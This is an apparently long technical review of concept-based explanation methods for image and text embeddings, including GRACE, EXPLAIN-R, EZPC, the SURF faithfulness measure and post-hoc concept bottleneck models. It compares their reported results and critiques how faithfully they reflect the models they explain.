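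Today's autoencoders do not meet the theorem's remaining requirement, a small reconstruction error. With 40 active concepts and activations of length 1, the bound in the proof allows a residual of at most about 0.007, but the squared errors on Pythia-160M and DINOv2 imply residuals of about 0.4 to 0.5. The theorem shows what would make lists unique, but experiments are needed to determine how stable they are in practice.

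### How much of a list survives retraining

Nelson and colleagues tested two signed variants of their own. The first, iSAE, adds an overlap penalty to AbsTopK that grows with the squared cosines between concepts likely to be active together. The second, iSAE-ME, also replaces the single encoding step with five. A single step computes each concept's entry separately, but later steps can correct for overlap.

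They trained each autoencoder several times with different random seeds and matched the concepts between each pair of runs. The overlap in the table is the number of concepts active in both runs for the same input, divided by the number active in at least one.

| Autoencoder | Error, Pythia-160M | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Error, DINOv2 | Overlap, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.519 |
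| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.356 |

For lists of 40 concepts, an overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs share about 23 concepts, while two AbsTopK runs share about 31. This gain on Pythia-160M is the best argument for signed coefficients in Nelson and colleagues' results, although the gain on DINOv2 is negligible.

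The overlap penalty made the lists more stable on DINOv2 but less stable on Pythia-160M. When Nelson and colleagues found the coefficients with orthogonal matching pursuit instead of the encoder, the penalty improved the overlap on both models, from 0.398 to 0.472 on Pythia-160M and from 0.374 to 0.386 on DINOv2. So the penalty seems to improve the dictionary, but the encoder doesn't always benefit.

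iSAE-ME had the lowest error on both models and the least stable lists. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor guide to whether a list would survive retraining. On the artificial data with independent random concepts, by contrast, iSAE-ME reached an overlap of 0.997. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training on real activations gets stuck in different solutions, and that the encoder itself is expressive enough.

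These numbers limit what a single list can show. If a list contains "apple" and "tomato", their weighted sum may describe the activation accurately even if the model does not represent the input as an apple and a tomato. Similarly, the model may still use colour when "red" is absent from the list. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which treats the set of active features as an input's signature, is also about the instability of whole sets. It is safer to train several autoencoders and report only the concepts that recur, but even those need a causal test because every run could share the same bias.

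### When a minus sign can be read

A negative coefficient is easiest to understand when both ends of a feature have a name. If positive coefficients mean "man" and negative ones mean "woman", a reader can interpret −1 without having to imagine the opposite of a man. "Tiger" has no such counterpart. A signed autoencoder could leave the negative side of a tiger feature unused, or save space by using it for something unrelated, such as legal language. In the second case, a negative coefficient would indicate legal language rather than the absence or opposite of a tiger.

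Wieciech and colleagues calculate the loss from such sharing. If two equally common concepts never occur together and their vectors have a cosine c ≤ 0, the best single direction for both loses a share (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. This share is zero for exact opposites and half for unrelated concepts at right angles. Training should therefore tend to pair opposites, but other concepts may still share a direction if the dictionary is small.

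The two signs of a feature often seem to stand for unrelated concepts. In Wieciech and colleagues' signed autoencoder, between 4 and 77 percent of features were active often enough with both signs to be measured, depending on the model and the location within it. But when a judge compared the two signs in a blinded audit, it could rarely name opposites, in this autoencoder or any other they tested. One of the clearer contrasts was between the phrase "Parent Revolution" and media owned by Rupert Murdoch, which few people would consider opposites.

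Wieciech and colleagues also intervened on the features. Pushing a single signed feature up or down had opposite effects on the model, but a pair of supposedly opposite non-negative features could not be used to control the model in both directions. A signed feature can therefore be causally faithful even when its positive and negative ends do not form a coherent concept.

The safest way to read a signed feature is to give it two labels, one from the inputs with the most positive coefficients and one from those with the most negative. The sign of a coefficient then determines which label applies. SpLiCE's words have only one label each, so readers cannot interpret its minus signs this way.

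Even a well-named axis can fail to show that both of its ends are present, because they cancel. If a representation were the sum of its contents, a man and a woman together would give (p + d) + (p − d) = 2p. A signed list would contain "2 person", while a non-negative list could contain "man" and "woman". Both would be exact, but only the second would include what a person would notice. Two-ended features are better suited to states that exclude each other, such as Wieciech and colleagues' example of a pressure that is either too high or too low.

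## GRACE: preserving relations between inputs instead of each embedding

SpLiCE and AbsTopK rebuild one embedding at a time, aiming for a weighted sum close to the original. Peirone and colleagues instead train GRACE, a method for images and videos, to preserve the similarities between inputs, so that two pictures with similar embeddings also have similar reconstructions, even if neither reconstruction is very close to its original.

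Peirone and colleagues argue that the difference in geometry between image and text embeddings rules out a full reconstruction from text vectors. This argument is more convincing for short lists with positive coefficients, which people can read, than for signed lists of hundreds of words. They also object that a solver working on one input at a time ignores how concepts behave across inputs, so nothing ensures that similar images get similar lists.

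### From similarities to weights

GRACE starts from the cosine between the embedding z and the text vector of each concept, αⱼ = cos(z, cⱼ). A large vocabulary contains many synonyms, so an image has a positive cosine with many concepts. GRACE therefore multiplies each αⱼ by a number gⱼ between 0 and 1, which a small network called the gate computes from z. The gate makes the strongest concepts more varied. Peirone and colleagues sorted a vocabulary into 120 clusters of related words and looked at the 25 strongest concepts for each class of images. These came from a median of 16 clusters with the gate and 9 without it.

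A softmax then turns the gated cosines into weights:

wⱼ = exp(gⱼαⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(gₖαₖ/τ), with τ = 0.05.

GRACE's concept weights are all positive and add up to 1, so a concept that points away from the image can get a smaller weight but never a negative one.

The softmax also gives every concept a nonzero weight. A concept with a cosine of 0.3 and a fully open gate gets e⁶, or about 400, times the weight of a concept whose gate is shut. But the ImageNet vocabulary has 18,490 concepts, so 50 open concepts at 0.3 would hold only about half of the total weight if all the others were shut. For videos, with 2,139 concepts, Peirone and colleagues report that the 50 largest weights add up to 0.73. The many small weights probably do little harm to the reconstruction, because nearly equal weights on thousands of concepts add roughly the same average vector to every input. But a reader sees only the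 top-ranked concepts, and the ranking has no natural cutoff.

To thin out the tail, training adds a penalty based on a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over sets of weights that add up to 1. For a setting ω between 0 and 1, the penalty is

(1 − ω) Σ log(wⱼ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant. Halving any weight well above ε lowers the penalty by the same amount, whatever the weight's size. Halving a tiny weight barely changes the reconstruction, while halving a large one changes it a lot, so training mostly shrinks the tail.

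### Keeping the similarities

The reconstruction is

z̃ = Q(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …),

where Q is an orthogonal matrix that GRACE learns once for all inputs. Q can rotate or reflect the concept vectors together, but it preserves their lengths and the angles between them. Two losses compare the reconstructions with the originals across a batch of training inputs. The isometry loss adds up the squared differences between cos(z̃ᵢ, z̃ₖ) and cos(zᵢ, zₖ) over all pairs. The retrieval loss is

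−log [exp(z̃ᵢ·zᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̃ᵢ·zₖ/τ)],

with all vectors scaled to length 1. It is small when each reconstruction is closer to its own original than to any other. A cosine of 0.4 with the original is good enough if the cosines with all the others are around 0.2.

Suppose photographs of a dog on a beach and a dog in a kitchen have embeddings with a cosine of 0.8, and the vectors for "dog", "beach" and "kitchen" are at right angles to each other. The lists 0.5 dog + 0.5 beach and 0.5 dog + 0.5 kitchen give reconstructions with a cosine of 0.5. Raising "dog" to 0.67 in both lists and lowering the other word to 0.33 brings the cosine to 0.8. The isometry loss influences how much weight two similar inputs share. It does not depend on which words they share, because replacing "dog" with "cat" in both lists would leave the loss unchanged if "cat" were also at right angles to the rest. The words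 come from the starting cosines, which the gate can only reduce.

Another loss compares the weights of two inputs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Training lowers this divergence for inputs of the same category and raises it for inputs of different categories. The categories are ImageNet's class labels or, for videos, activities such as cooking. GRACE therefore needs no concept labels but uses human labels for inputs, whereas SpLiCE uses neither.

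In principle, preserving similarities is close to reconstructing the embeddings. Two sets of vectors with identical lengths and pairwise cosines differ only by a rotation or reflection. A version of GRACE that matched every similarity exactly could therefore reconstruct every embedding exactly, apart from its length, by applying one rotation or reflection to all the concept vectors.

Peirone and colleagues tested how much that freedom matters by replacing Q with other maps. They used a vocabulary of 700 concepts and two video benchmarks. In EgoMCQ, the model chooses which of five clips fits a text query. Agreement is the share of questions on which the reconstruction leads to the same answer as the original embedding. The other column shows the correlation between GRACE's weights and human judgements of how similar two videos are.

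| Map applied to the concept vectors | Agreement | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 53.9 |
| Orthogonal (GRACE) | 77.9 | 51.0 |
| Any linear map | 79.9 | 48.3 |
| Small neural network | 80.4 | 47.9 |

With no map, GRACE agreed with the original model less often than SpLiCE did (70.4 percent), so its relational losses alone did not beat fitting each embedding separately. Adding a map raised GRACE's agreement above SpLiCE's, but the more freely the concept vectors could move, the less the weights matched people's judgements. An unrestricted linear map can stretch and merge directions, which changes how the words relate to each other. Peirone and colleagues chose the orthogonal map as a compromise.

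### EXPLAIN-R: concepts from captions

EXPLAIN-R, the method in *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* (Hoang-Xuan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), also preserves similarities. It learns a surrogate representation, a linear combination of concepts evident in the image, and trains it to match the similarities CLIP assigns between instances. A concept's score is its contribution to the surrogate. Participants in a user study rated these explanations as more relevant, complete and useful.

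The evidence that a concept is in the image comes from outside CLIP. Peirone and colleagues describe a procedure in which a captioning model, BLIP-2, writes ten captions per image, and each concept starts with a value equal to its relative frequency in those captions. This should keep out many absent concepts, since few captions for a photograph of a laptop would mention a chimney. But because the captions come from another model, they may name an object that CLIP failed to represent, and they are unlikely to mention an association such as the one CLIP may have between kimonos and dolls.

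### Accuracy and agreement

Peirone and colleagues measure faithfulness by prediction agreement, which they adopt from EXPLAIN-R. Here it is the share of images that get the same class before and after reconstruction, so it can show whether borrowing evidence in this way changes the predicted class.

On ImageNet, the methods rank differently by accuracy than by agreement with CLIP. The last column follows from the other two. A method and CLIP cannot both be right more often than the method is right, so any agreement beyond the method's accuracy must consist of shared mistakes.

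| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with CLIP | Same mistake as CLIP, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.92 | – | – |
| SpLiCE | 42.91 | 51.33 | 8.4 |
| EXPLAIN-R | 50.77 | 50.19 | 0 |
| GRACE | 48.04 | 60.15 | 12.1 |
| EXPLAIN-R, using CLIP's own similarities | 52.51 | 67.72 | 15.2 |

EXPLAIN-R is more accurate than GRACE, but its rate of agreement with CLIP is ten percentage points lower. Because its accuracy is higher than that rate, EXPLAIN-R must be right about some images that CLIP gets wrong. This is good in a classifier, but an explanation of CLIP should reproduce CLIP's mistakes, because auditors are often looking for them. GRACE gives the same wrong answer as CLIP on at least 12 percent of all images.

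The gap can be wider in retrieval. When matching captions to photographs in MSCOCO, CLIP ranked the right photograph first for 47.5 percent of captions and EXPLAIN-R for 47.4 percent, yet the two ranked the same photograph first for only 39.7 percent. GRACE was right less often, for 33.6 percent of captions, but its first choice matched CLIP's for 47.4 percent.

The table's last row shows a variant of EXPLAIN-R in which Peirone and colleagues replaced the captions with the concepts whose text vectors were most similar to the image in CLIP and changed nothing else. On ImageNet, agreement rose by more than 17 points and accuracy rose slightly, so the captions caused much of the disagreement. The variant also beat GRACE on both measures, which weakens the case for GRACE's losses. EXPLAIN-R trains on the same image-text similarities that zero-shot classification uses. But GRACE agreed with CLIP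 more often on the datasets that neither method had trained on (42 versus 35 percent for flowers and 67 versus 61 percent for food).

Agreement depends only on the top answer, so it misses any change in how strongly a model favours that answer. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) proposes building a surrogate that maps an explanation to the model's outputs, then measuring the loss between the surrogate's outputs and the model's. Agreement on the top class is a coarse version of that loss.

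### SpLiCE retested

The same experiments independently test SpLiCE, for which Bhalla and colleagues claim "high downstream performance" in their abstract. On ImageNet, SpLiCE's accuracy was 19 points lower than CLIP's, and almost half of its predictions differed from CLIP's. Bhalla and colleagues reported losses of zero to nine points on four other datasets. ImageNet is harder, with 1,000 classes that include many similar species, and the two groups also used different CLIP models. Peirone and colleagues give SpLiCE's list lengths only for videos (about 42 words per clip on EgoMCQ), so their ImageNet results don't show how much of the loss a longer list would have recovered.

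SpLiCE also used a different vocabulary from GRACE, taken from LAION captions instead of generated captions of ImageNet pictures. This explains part of the gap between them on flowers. GRACE agreed with CLIP on 41.8 percent of flower pictures with its ImageNet vocabulary and 31.9 percent with LAION words, compared with 26.1 percent for SpLiCE. On ImageNet, the change of vocabulary lowered GRACE's score by only 0.3 points. Peirone and colleagues call GRACE robust to the choice of vocabulary, but the flower result does not support this. Even with its ImageNet vocabulary, GRACE named only 32 percent of the flowers correctly, about half of CLIP's 63 percent.

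SpLiCE's results were closer to GRACE's on videos. On Charades-Ego, a dataset of everyday actions, SpLiCE recognised actions slightly better than GRACE (mean average precision 26.9 against 26.0), but its predictions matched the original model's less often (29.7 against 35.2).

### Matching people's judgements of similarity

ConVisBench contains 610 pairs of videos that people rated from 1 to 5 for similarity in five respects: main action, subjects, objects, location and order of actions. Peirone and colleagues measured how closely each method's ranking of the pairs by similarity matched people's, using Spearman's correlation multiplied by 100. The embeddings came from Perception Encoder, a newer image-text model.

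| Source of the similarity | What it compares | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | Video with the other video's caption | 51.7 |
| SpLiCE's reconstructions | Video with the other video's caption | 44.7 |
| GRACE's reconstructions | Video with the other video's caption | 41.5 |
| EXPLAIN-R's surrogates | Video with the other video's caption | 37.2 |
| SpLiCE's weights | Video with video | 50.9 |
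| GRACE's weights | Video with video | 56.3 |

GRACE's weights score higher than the original embeddings, but the two scores come from different comparisons. Peirone and colleagues conclude from them that the concept bottleneck keeps the relevant information and filters out noise. Only the comparison between a video and a caption treats embeddings and reconstructions alike, and there GRACE loses ten points and falls below SpLiCE. The missing baseline is the cosine similarity between the original embeddings of the two videos.

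The results for location suggest that this baseline could matter. GRACE's weights scored 56.3 on location, while the original embeddings scored 44.4 when compared with captions. DINOv2, an image network trained without text, scored 57.4 by comparing the videos directly. Captions may contain too little information about where a video takes place. Without location, GRACE's lead over the original embeddings shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.8.

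Two other choices help GRACE's weights. Peirone and colleagues compare them by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which training had already reduced between videos of the same activity, but compare SpLiCE's weights by the sum of absolute differences, which no training had adjusted. GRACE also needed the full vocabulary of 2,139 concepts to reach 56.3. With 700 concepts it scored 51.0, slightly below the original embeddings.

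Correlation with people's ratings also doesn't prove that the weights contain the property people rated. GRACE's weights correlated at 51.6 with judgements about the order of actions, even though GRACE produces one list per clip and does not represent order. Videos that are similar in one respect tend to be similar in others, so a list of objects and actions can predict the ratings for order.

If a fair comparison still found that the weights matched people's judgments better than the model's embeddings did, the weights would have to rank some pairs of videos differently from the model, because identical rankings would have identical correlations with people's judgments. The weights would then describe the videos better but represent less faithfully how the model compares them. Filtering out what people consider irrelevant is useful for sorting videos, but in an explanation it can hide information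 that the model may use.

### What the weights retain

GRACE's concept weights also lose some information about the activity in a clip. Peirone and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers to recognise 25 kinds of activity, such as cooking or sports, from the concept weights alone. They penalised the absolute values of the coefficients so that the classifiers would use few concepts. On about 9,200 held-out clips, mean average precision was 86.1 with SpLiCE's weights and 72.5 with GRACE's. Adding the loss that uses activity labels raised GRACE's score only to 73.3.

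The probe used 28.5 of GRACE's concepts, compared with 633.2 of SpLiCE's. These figures count the concepts that the classifiers use, and a single SpLiCE list is much shorter than 633 words. GRACE's concepts were also more specific to one activity, scoring 53 out of 100 for specificity, against 9 for SpLiCE's. So SpLiCE's weights let the probe recognise activities more accurately, but the information was spread over many more words. A stronger penalty would make a probe on SpLiCE's weights use fewer concepts too, but would make it somewhat less accurate. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of concepts would show whether each of GRACE's concepts carries more information.

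For a few pairs of videos, Peirone and colleagues also set the largest concept weight to zero, rescaled the rest and measured the similarity again. It dropped sharply with SpLiCE and hardly changed with GRACE. They count this in GRACE's favour because the videos still resembled each other in other ways. But it also means that the top concept contributed little to the similarity, or that other concepts carried the same information. In either case, the test doesn't show which concepts the model relies on, and Peirone and colleagues don't claim that GRACE's concepts cause the model's behaviour.

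### "Chile" and "tokyo"

GRACE's strongest concepts, averaged over ImageNet's volcano images, were "volcano", "chile", "view towards" and "indonesia". For rickshaws, they were "tokyo", "flower delivery", "bike" and "fast delivery". "Casio g", apparently a fragment of a watch's name, was the strongest concept for both digital watches and cassette players.

SpLiCE can add a word merely to offset the side effects of another, but GRACE can hardly do so. Each of its weights depends on the word's own cosine with the image, which the gate can only lower, so "tokyo" could not have led the list unless the model had placed rickshaws fairly close to that word. This fits Kazmierczak and colleagues' finding that CLIP's scores followed what usually accompanies an object more than what was visible. "Rickshaw" is not among the four concepts that Peirone and colleagues print, so it is still possible that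 the dictionary lacks the word or that the gate excluded it.

Place names also make it harder to say whether a concept is absent from an image. A photograph of a volcano in Chile shows Chile, though few people could tell. Peirone and colleagues describe the pattern as a correlation between objects and locations and do not report where the photographs were taken. If "chile" had as much weight for volcanoes in Iceland, the model would be associating Chile with volcanoes in general, but it might be recognising the landscape if the weight were high only for Chilean volcanoes.

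The weight on "tokyo" could come from the rickshaws themselves or from something else in the street, such as a sign in Japanese. Peirone and colleagues trained a version of GRACE that could show which, using TIPSv2, a model whose vectors for separate image patches can also be compared with text. This version located labelled objects better than ConceptScope, an earlier method based on sparse autoencoders, with an average precision of 0.482 against 0.399.

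## Testing concept explanations against a classifier's own output

GRACE and most of the other methods explain an embedding, but someone auditing a model usually wants to know why it chose one label over another. A concept can be prominent in an embedding without affecting the label. It can also affect the label by being absent. For example, a bird with no red is unlikely to be a cardinal, so the lack of red counts in favour of a blue species such as the indigo bunting.

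An explanation of a decision involves two signs for each concept. The sign of presence is positive if the image has more of the concept than some neutral level, and negative if it has less. The sign of effect is positive if more of the concept would raise a class's score, and negative if it would lower it. Multiplying the two gives the sign of the concept's contribution to the score, so a concept that counts against the class contributes positively when the image has less of it than the neutral level.

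### Class scores as sums of products

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, present a method called EZPC that computes both factors. It learns one vector aⱼ for each concept and takes its inner product with the image embedding v and with the text embedding tₖ of each label. These inner products are the concept's activations for the image and for the label. The score of label k is

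score(k) = Σⱼ (v·aⱼ)(tₖ·aⱼ).

The activations in this table are invented, for a photograph of an indigo bunting.

| Concept | Image | "Indigo bunting" | Product | "Cardinal" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue body | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.3 | −0.15 |
| red face | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.7 | −0.28 |
| wings | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Total | | | 0.92 | | −0.01 |

"Red face" adds 0.20 to the bunting's score although the bird has no red face. "Wings" contributes most to that score, but it contributes just as much to the cardinal's, so it does not explain why the bunting scored higher.

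EZPC explains a prediction by listing the ten concepts with the largest products for the predicted label. Such a list presents "red face" at 0.20 in the same way as "blue body" at 0.30, so a reader would conclude that the bird has a red face. Ozdemir and colleagues describe a product as large when the image and label both strongly activate the concept, but it can also be large when both activations are negative. Their lists include concepts absent from the image, such as "a hammock" for a picture of the sea. They attribute these to associations with the class, which is plausible for a hammock, but printing the two activations separately would show whether any of them come from two negative activations.

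### What ties a name to a direction

The concept vectors start as CLIP's text embeddings of phrases that GPT-3 wrote for the classes, 4,751 of them for ImageNet. Without training, their accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet was 1.3 percent on one group of classes and zero on the rest. The likely cause is that the phrases' embeddings are similar, with an average cosine of 0.69 with one another. If A is the matrix with the concept vectors as columns, the score equals v(AAᵀ)tₖ, which would be CLIP's own score if AAᵀ were the identity matrix. Instead, AAᵀ greatly magnifies the direction the embeddings share, so almost every image gets the label that lies furthest along that direction.

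Training adjusts A with two losses. The reconstruction loss compares the distribution of scores over the labels with CLIP's, and the matching loss penalises the squared distance between A and the original phrase vectors. Training used 80 percent of the classes. In the table, accuracy is the harmonic mean of accuracy on those classes and accuracy on the held-out classes, and agreement is the share of images that EZPC and CLIP give the same label.

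| Dataset | CLIP's accuracy | EZPC's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.693 | 0.682 | 93% |
| CUB (birds) | 0.474 | 0.465 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.408 | 0.403 | 80% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.362 | 0.352 | 80% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.530 | 0.481 | 72% |

The products in each explanation add up exactly to EZPC's own score, so Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction. But EZPC's label differs from CLIP's for a fifth of the images in Places365, even though their accuracies differ by only one point.

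The sum also doesn't support the concepts' names. Swapping the names "red face" and "blue body" would leave every score unchanged, so only the matching loss connects a vector to its phrase. When the reconstruction loss had 100 times its usual weight, accuracy rose by a point, but unrelated concepts appeared among the top ten. Even at the usual weight, the learned vectors had an average cosine of only 0.65 with their own phrases, less than the 0.69 between two different phrases. Ozdemir and colleagues interpret the 0.65 as a sign that the vectors kept their meanings. That may be right, since much of the 0.69 comes from the shared direction, but a better test would measure how often a learned vector is closer to its own phrase than to any other.

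### Three tests of EZPC's concepts

One test checks whether a concept activates in the right part of an image. For photographs of indigo buntings, Ozdemir and colleagues picked "a blue-gray body" as a positive concept and "a red face" as a negative one, and mapped each concept's activation across the image patches. The strongest patch for the blue-gray body fell on the bird in 96.7 percent of the images, compared with 1.7 percent for the red face. The result supports the sign of presence for two hand-picked concepts and one species. It does not test the sign of effect, because the maps use only the image's activations. The maps also set negative values to zero, so they cannot distinguish a neutral concept from one that counts as missing.

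In another test, they removed the ten largest products from the score, which changed the predicted label for 16.9 percent of 5,000 images. Removing ten random products changed it for 1.4 percent. They conclude that CLIP uses these concepts causally. But removing the largest terms from a sum is bound to lower it more than removing random ones, and, as in SpLiCE's glasses experiment, the edit changed the method's own version of the score.

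Removing the top ten concepts lowered the predicted label's score by 0.23 on average. CLIP's scores for competing labels usually differ by a few hundredths, and EZPC learns to reproduce those differences, so a drop of 0.23 in the predicted label's score alone would have changed nearly every prediction. Since 83 percent of predictions stayed the same, the competing labels' scores must have fallen by about as much. Most of the top concepts, like "wings" in the example, evidently raise the scores of the predicted label and its competitors together. Ranking concepts by the difference between their products for the top two labels would better explain the prediction.

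A third measurement is the number of active concepts. An image had on average 490 concepts with a product above 0.01, which together contribute at least 4.9. The top ten, which are all a reader sees, therefore make up less than 5 percent of the positive contributions.

### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that deletion tests are unreliable in general because nobody knows which value removes a concept completely without affecting the others. Zero is the usual choice, but with signed activations zero can mean neutral rather than absent, so setting the bunting's −0.4 for "red face" to zero would represent its face as redder. Deletion can also produce embeddings unlike those of real images, and a network's response to them may have little to do with its normal behaviour.

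Kumar and Ahuja prefer to build a surrogate, a formula that predicts the classifier's output from the explanation alone. Two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, came with surrogates, but Kumar and Ahuja find three flaws in them. First, a reader could not do the calculations in their head, because both surrogates reconstruct the embedding and then run the classifier's own final layer on it, ConceptSHAP with the help of a trained network of a million parameters. Second, both ignore the importance scores that the explanation assigns to its concepts, so wrong scores don't affect the result. Third, both check only the predicted or correct class.

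Their own measure, SURF, uses the simplest possible surrogate. If pₖ is the activation of concept k and αᵢₖ its importance for class i, the predicted score is

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pₖ,

plus the classifier's constant for that class. The activation supplies the sign of presence and the importance supplies the sign of effect. SURF then measures the average absolute error over the scores of all classes, and half the sum of the absolute errors in their probabilities. If the classifier gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the probability error is 0.3, although the top class is the same.

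To compare the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built an explanation that is exact by design. Each class of an image classifier gets one concept, the direction of its weight vector, and the vector's length is the concept's importance. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts too. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each surrogate picked the same class as the classifier.

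| Surrogate | Exact explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0 | 9.0 | 97.6 |
| ICE | 100 | 100 | 3.3 |
| SURF | 100 | 97.5 | 1.3 |

ConceptSHAP's surrogate scored best when the explanation was meaningless, and ICE's surrogate scored the same when the importances were random. SURF's top-class agreement also barely changed with random importances, but its probability error rose from 0 to 0.862, close to the 0.883 for a fully random explanation. So prediction agreement can stay near 100 percent while an explanation gets almost everything else about the output wrong.

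The test favours SURF somewhat, because the exact explanation has the same form as SURF's surrogate. It also shows a limit of any such measure, since a class's weight vector is a perfectly faithful explanation with a single concept, but nobody knows what that concept means. Kumar and Ahuja therefore advise pairing SURF with a separate test of interpretability.

### Seven methods under SURF

The main comparison used a ResNet-50 that classifies 101 kinds of objects, and allowed five concepts per class. All seven methods find their concepts in the network's embeddings instead of starting from words.

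| Method | How it finds concepts | Same top class | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | Training directions to preserve accuracy | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | Non-negative factorisation | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | Non-negative factorisation | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | Subspaces of several dimensions | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | Subspaces, with image segmentation | 99.7% | 0.384 |
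| SAE | Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder's explanations put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. On a second task, estimating people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's own estimate by 3.7 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. ICE and CRAFT could not run on this task because their factorisation requires non-negative embeddings, and the network's vision transformer produces embeddings with negative entries.

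One reason they give for the errors is that most of the methods learn each class's concepts only from images of that class, and these concepts fit other images badly. Another reason is that ICE, MCD and HU-MCD account for the whole output only if they include the residual, which has no name to show a reader.

Some of the gap may instead come from differences in what the importances measure. CRAFT's importances measure how sensitive a class score is to a concept. They have no sign, so they cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, and they were not designed as weights in a sum. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set the importances to the inner products of the class's weights with the concept directions, which are exactly the weights SURF's formula requires. Kumar and Ahuja would reply that a reader has only the published importances to combine. That is a fair criticism of CRAFT's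 explanations, but it leaves open whether CRAFT's concepts would do well with better importances.

As the number of concepts increased, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse, and the sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. SURF works only at a network's final layer, where the step from embedding to class scores is linear.

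### Accurate classifiers with misnamed concepts

A surrogate test checks the path from concept activations to output, but not whether each activation measures the concept it is named after. This problem is most acute for post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which freeze a trained network, learn a projection from its embeddings to concept scores, and train a new classifier on those scores alone. The scores fully determine the output, so an explanation in terms of them can be exact. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) ask whether the score for "red" tracks red. They call a projection faithful if its scores match the true concepts in the images, which differs from faithfulness to the network's reasoning.

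High accuracy does not show that a bottleneck's concepts are meaningful, because random projections do nearly as well. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, x and y, and two meaningless "concepts" have the scores x + 2y and 3x − y. A classifier can recover x and y from these scores and classify as if there were no bottleneck. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that this recovery is possible whenever the embeddings lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than there are concepts. On CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size.

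The test of the concepts themselves used artificial images of single objects in 36 classes, which differ in shape, colour and texture. It compared the trained classifier with a fixed rule based on the literal meaning of the concept scores, so that a red striped square must score high on "red", "striped" and "square". Random guessing would be correct 2.8 percent of the time.

| How the projection learned its concepts | Accuracy of the concepts | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
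|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Very different images, true labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task images, a quarter of labels random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier was nearly perfect in every row, even where the fixed rule did little better than guessing. When the labels came from Grounding DINO, a model that finds described objects in pictures, the classifier must have learned to use scores that did not measure the concepts they were named after.

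The second row illustrates one cause of failure, a mismatch between the images used to learn the concepts and the images of the task. "Striped" may look different in a collection of fabrics than on a small square. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate the mismatch by training a simple classifier to tell the two sets of embeddings apart. If its error rate is ε, the estimated divergence is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the sets are indistinguishable and 2 when the classifier makes no errors. Across pairings of four image sets, this estimate correlated with the loss of concept accuracy at above 0.9. It requires no concept labels for the task, so researchers can use it to check for likely failures before relying on a bottleneck.

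The other cause is systematic error in labels that another model supplies. Let c̃ be the supplied label, c* the true one and f(x) the embedding. A projection trained to convergence on c̃ is also the best one for c* if the average of

(c̃ − c*) f(x)

is zero, meaning that the labelling errors are uncorrelated with the embedding. If a labelling model reports a boat whenever it sees water, the errors follow the water and the projection learns "water" under the name "boat". The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated significantly with the embeddings, both for the artificial shapes and for photographs of birds.

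Schmalwasser and colleagues use the same condition to explain why the random errors in the third row are harmless, but random flips do not quite meet it. A flip can only lower a label of 1 or raise a label of 0, so the errors correlate with the true concept and with any part of the embedding that tracks it. The projection still works because, when a quarter of the labels are flipped, 75 percent of red objects keep the label "red" and only 25 percent of other objects get it. The scores become less confident but stay on the right side of one half.

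The correlation is also a doubtful guide to choosing a labelling model. It was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so Schmalwasser and colleagues would prefer that model by this criterion, but its concepts gave the worst result with the fixed rule. Geometric shapes on a white background differ greatly from the photographs these models learned from, so the failures may be less severe on ordinary pictures.

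### When an absence is plausible

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) looks for combinations of concepts that determine a prediction. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. Each concept has the sign of its cosine with the centred embedding. For photographs of deer, one contrastive explanation is "rack" with a positive sign and "industrial" with a negative sign.

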